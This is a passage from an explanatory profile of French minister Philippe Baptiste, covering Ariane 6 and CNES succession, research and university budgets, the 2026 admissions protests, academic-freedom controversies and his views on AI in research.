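Ariane 6 reached orbit on its first flight and released several small satellites. A fault in an auxiliary power unit then prevented the upper stage from restarting its engine to leave orbit as planned. The flight achieved the main purpose of the test, but Europe did not yet have a regular launch service. The first commercial mission followed in March 2025, after Baptiste had left CNES.

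Ariane 6 is a single-use rocket, so its arrival did not remove the cost advantage he had described in 2021. CNES was working with partners on technology for reusable successors, including Prometheus and two test vehicles, Themis and Callisto. Neither vehicle had flown by the end of his term.

### Succession, and space again

Lionel Suchet became interim head when Baptiste joined the government. Gallois and Pinaud (2025) interviewed him for Le Monde early that year, as job cuts at NASA raised questions about cooperation with the United States.

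In March 2025 Macron proposed François Jacq, an engineer who was running the French atomic energy commission, to succeed Baptiste. Deputies questioned Jacq on 29 April, and he took over on 23 May. Saint Martin (2026), the deputy who reported on Jacq's renewal, noted that his first appointment covered only the rest of Baptiste's five-year term.

Baptiste's ministry took on responsibility for space in October 2025, the first time a research minister had held it since July 2020. CNES (2026) announced that on 15 April 2026 the cabinet, which included Baptiste, gave Jacq a full five-year term, after Macron had proposed him and parliamentary committees had held hearings and voted. Baptiste now holds the research and space portfolios, two of the three that supervise the agency, and the defence minister holds the third.

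## What has he done and argued as research minister?

Baptiste was promoted from minister delegate to full minister in October 2025 and given his own ministry, but his programme changed little. In February 2025 he told deputies that his two priorities were young people and national sovereignty, meaning that research should keep France from depending on others for its strategic interests. In October he told them his priorities were much the same.

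### A cut and an increase in the same budget

On 19 February 2025 Marie Mesmeur, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, accused the government of cutting research and higher education by €930 million, from €31.83 billion in the 2024 budget to €30.90 billion in the 2025 draft. Baptiste answered that his ministry's budget was rising by €137 million, according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Compte rendu n° 28* (2025).

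Both figures can be right. Mesmeur's figure covers a budget heading that several ministries share. Baptiste's ministry then controlled three of the programmes under it, which fund universities, research bodies such as CNRS, and student grants and services. The rest of the money went to other ministries, for purposes that included dismantling nuclear installations. If his three programmes gained €137 million while the whole heading lost €930 million, the other programmes must have lost almost €1.1 billion. Baptiste did not dispute the overall fall, but said it was wrong to suggest that it hit universities.

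The universities' programme gained €300 million, but this didn't necessarily leave them better off, because €200 million was to cover higher pension contributions and €100 million was for pay measures under the long-term research funding law. Virginie Duby-Muller, a conservative deputy who welcomed the extra money, said it would not make up for inflation.

Mesmeur also said that 60 of the 75 universities had run a deficit in 2024. Baptiste replied that universities together held more than €5 billion in reserves, up from €3.4 billion in 2018. He admitted that some universities had none and that research projects already under way accounted for much of the total.

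He was more cautious about concentrating research money. The head of CNRS, Antoine Petit, had proposed to favour about a quarter of its laboratories, which he called "key labs". Many researchers objected, and the government suspended the plan. Baptiste, once the second-ranking scientist at CNRS, defended its right to set its own scientific policy, but said it should have discussed this plan with the ministry first. He also argued that laboratories that were excellent now would not necessarily remain so.

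The draft budget for 2026 followed a similar pattern. The figures come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on 28 October 2025:

| Programme | 2026 draft, € billion | Change from 2025, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 15.6 | +157 |
| Research bodies | 8.2 | +44 |
| Student life | 3.2 | −26 |
| Space | 1.8 | +38 |

Alexandre Portier, the deputy who reported on the university part, generally approved of it. But he pointed out that the state would cover only €81 million of a further rise in pension costs, which the university presidents' association, France Universités, put at €200 million. Universities would have to find the other €119 million themselves. The state's €81 million, together with €87 million for the research funding law, more than used up the increase.

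Baptiste's tone at that autumn's hearings made matters worse. Snesup-FSU's *Lettre flash n° 122* (2025), a lecturers' union newsletter, accused him of contempt. According to the union, when senators described severe financial difficulties on 29 October, he replied that the universities' situation was "not Zola either", a reference to the novelist of nineteenth-century poverty. The union also said he had called universities and academics a *bande de nuls*, roughly a useless bunch. That insult is harder to judge without the sentence around it, and the union was a party to the quarrel.

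By December he was more conciliatory. News Tank (2025) quoted him telling university leaders that the state had left some costs uncovered and that "there is no debate about that". He added that universities' annual budget had grown by €5 billion in ten years, but that the state had also given them many new tasks, "perhaps too many". He promised to examine those tasks at a national conference on university funding in early 2026.

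The government announced a further €500 million for 2027. On 7 December 2026, after two months of protests, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that the school and higher education ministries would together receive €2 billion more than in 2026. The transcript in info.gouv.fr's *Budget 2027* (2026) shows that the €2 billion includes increases already in the draft budget, so only part of it was a response to the protesters.

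### Who should get into university?

When Baptiste says the French system "selects by failure", he means that students have a right to enrol even if they have little chance of getting a degree. In February 2025 he gave deputies the example of school leavers with a vocational *baccalauréat*. About 7% of them enter a bachelor's course, and fewer than 5% of those succeed. Some 54% take a two-year technical course instead, and nearly half of those finish it on time. At the time, he suggested giving the weaker students preparatory teaching rather than turning them away.

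He has been careful not to go further. On a visit to Rouen in February 2026, he guaranteed that "everyone will have a place" (Paris Normandie, *Université de Rouen*, 2026). At the Senate hearing on 30 June where he called the system hypocritical, he also promised that tuition fees would not rise before the 2027 presidential election (Public Sénat).

The committee that heard him was less cautious, and recommended in September that the *baccalauréat* should no longer give automatic access to higher education. Its report, by the conservative senator Laurence Garnier, also proposed higher fees and new rules for grants. The committee's Communist chairman, Pierre Ouzoulias, and its other left-wing members did not endorse the report (David's *Fin du droit d'accès pour les bacheliers, hausse des frais d’inscription* (2026)). Baptiste neither adopted nor rejected the idea of ending automatic access.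 He said that the place of the *baccalauréat* should be discussed during the presidential campaign (Public Sénat's *Accès à l’Université* (2026)). That was realistic eight months before the election, but it meant that he offered no solution to the problem he had described.

### From blockades to 60,000 places

The protests began in high schools in late September 2026 and reached universities within about two weeks. Pupils and students wanted more university places, an end to selection, better grants and less crowded classes. A group of youth unions asked for 250,000 new places in higher education as part of a €10 billion package. On 5 October, the day before a national demonstration, Baptiste said he feared the movement would flare up across the country (LCP's *Lycées bloqués*).

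On 26 October, after Lecornu met the youth organisations, Baptiste and the education minister, Édouard Geffray, presented the government's first large offer. Yaktu's *Parcoursup évoluera en 2027 avant d’être remplacé en 2028* (2026), an article on a French news digest site, describes the measures. Parcoursup, the admissions platform that Baptiste had helped to launch, would stay for 2027, but courses would have to explain their criteria and refusals more clearly. A new system would replace it in 2028. The government also promised 15,000 more places, grants that rise with inflation, and €5 billion for buildings, although €4 billion of that was loans to the regions, which run the high schools.

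Baptiste argued for replacing Parcoursup gradually. University presidents had a practical reason to agree, since popular courses would still have more applicants than places if the platform disappeared, and universities might have to draw lots again. The protesters wanted to end selection itself, which clearer explanations of refusals would not do. One student union dismissed the offer as "crumbs", according to Times Higher Education's *France to replace admissions platform after weeks of protests* (2026).

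On 4 November Baptiste and Geffray appealed for calm, describing the remaining blockades as "residual" but harmful to students (Carbonnet (2026), in *Mouvement lycéen*). Eight days later some universities were still closed when Lecornu wrote to their presidents to confirm 5,000 extra places in bachelor's courses (Public Sénat's *Mouvement étudiant* (2026)). On 17 November Baptiste told senators that the conflict was affecting 20 to 30% of higher education institutions every day. That figure may include milder disruption than a blockade, but it is hard to reconcile with "residual". He also expected even more bachelor's students than usual to fail that year (Barbarit). At the same hearing he confirmed that grants would follow inflation and that meals would stay at one euro for all students (Public Sénat's *Budget 2027* (2026)).

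This was not enough for the lecturers. In a statement of 27 November, *Fortes mobilisations dans les universités*, the union Snesup-FSU called on the ministry to respond to the anger in universities.

On 7 December Lecornu announced 60,000 new places, four times the October figure, with 30,000 of them due in 2027. He also promised grants for another 100,000 students, which would bring the total to a record 750,000 (Xinhua's *France to add 60,000 higher education places to soothe angry students* (2026)). The new places are about a quarter of what the youth unions had asked for.

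FAGE, the country's largest student organisation, claimed "major victories" and called for an end to the street protests, according to Euronews' *Plus de places à l'université et de bourses* (2026). The university presidents also welcomed the plan, in France Universités' *Annonces du gouvernement pour l’enseignement supérieur* (2026). Other youth organisations were not satisfied, according to Boursorama's *De nouvelles mesures pour les lycéens et étudiants* (2026).

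The prime minister made the most expensive promises, so they are little evidence of Baptiste's own influence. His influence is clearer on Parcoursup, where the government adopted the gradual approach he defended. Lecornu said a bill on the platform would be ready within weeks, but the president's term ends in mid-May 2027, so a different government will have to make the new system work.

### Academic freedom and its conditions

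In February 2025 Baptiste told deputies that he would accept no compromise on academic freedom, and he repeated this position in the Senate that spring. A deputy from the far-right National Rally soon complained that CNRS researchers were working on HelloQuitteX, a project that helped people leave the social network X. Baptiste replied that their laboratory was well known for its mathematical analysis of social networks, that the project was a minor part of its work, and that a review had so far found no misconduct.

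He was also quick to criticise the United States. In March 2025 he said American border officials had turned away a French space researcher because his phone contained messages criticising the Trump administration's research policy. The American authorities denied this and said the man was carrying confidential material from Los Alamos, a government laboratory. Outsiders could not check either account.

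That month Baptiste asked French research institutions how they could take in scientists who wanted to leave the United States. In April the government launched Choose France for Science, a programme that pays part of the cost of bringing researchers to France. The state's share comes from the government's investment office, not Baptiste's budget, so it did not directly take money from French universities. But host institutions had to pay the rest of the cost, and many universities were in deficit at the time.

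His position was harder to defend in November 2025, when the Collège de France, a prestigious research and teaching institution in Paris, cancelled a conference on Palestine and Europe a few days beforehand. The historian Henry Laurens had organised it with an Arab research centre in Paris. Critics in the press and an anti-racism group had called the list of speakers one-sided. Baptiste also raised concerns with the institution's head, Thomas Römer, who decided to cancel the conference. Baptiste then publicly called the decision responsible.

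Many academics saw this as censorship under political pressure. Baptiste replied that the decision was Römer's and that defending academic freedom meant defending free, respectful debate open to several views. The organisers held the conference at the research centre instead, and a Paris court declined to order the Collège de France to host it.

His reply was consistent with what he had told deputies nine months earlier. He had said that universities must have room for debate about Gaza, but that the debate must be pluralist and not slide into anti-Zionism, which he said led to antisemitism. He had also praised institutions that allowed a conference only if it guaranteed a range of opinions (Assemblée nationale).

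This rule makes sense for a political meeting on campus. It fits a scholarly conference less well, because specialists normally choose speakers for their work rather than to balance opinions. A request for balance also carries more weight from a minister than from a colleague, because the minister oversees the institution and its funding. Baptiste's concerns could therefore carry weight without his ordering the cancellation.

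### What he has said about artificial intelligence

Baptiste is responsible for public research and the training of students. He has never been the minister in charge of AI, a portfolio that Clara Chappaz held until October 2025 and Anne Le Hénanff then took over. He attended the science days held before the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and set out his views in more detail at the hearing on 19 February.

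He told deputies that few of his colleagues wrote papers without generative AI, and that it was transforming whole fields of experimental research, including biology, materials science and the search for new medicines. "This is only the beginning", he said. He thought it was no longer possible to design courses without taking AI into account, and wanted students to learn early how its algorithms work and what their limits are.

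His description of those limits is now outdated. He said that AI "only repeats and connects what already exists", though more gracefully than a parrot, and that it therefore reproduced biases people had to learn to spot.

The point about bias does not depend on the rest of the remark, because a system trained on skewed examples can pick up the skew whether or not it can produce something new. But by autumn 2026 AI had proved important new theorems, some of them in a field close to Baptiste's own. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described two of OpenAI's proofs in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 6 October the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz,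 a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

The remark would not describe a limit of AI if it were defended on the grounds that every proof connects existing ideas, because that is equally true of the proofs in Baptiste's scheduling papers.

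Besides bias, he named disinformation, which he said social networks and sometimes AI amplified. Asked about fake scientific papers, he said researchers in each field should agree on international rules, for instance through their journals, and governments should give them tools rather than decide for them. He was concerned about dependence on other countries across research as a whole, but he listed AI and electronic components among the fields where France had to choose priorities and concentrate its money. The state has research programmes on AI chips and on methods for evaluating AI systems. Catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of very capable systems, did not come up at the hearing.
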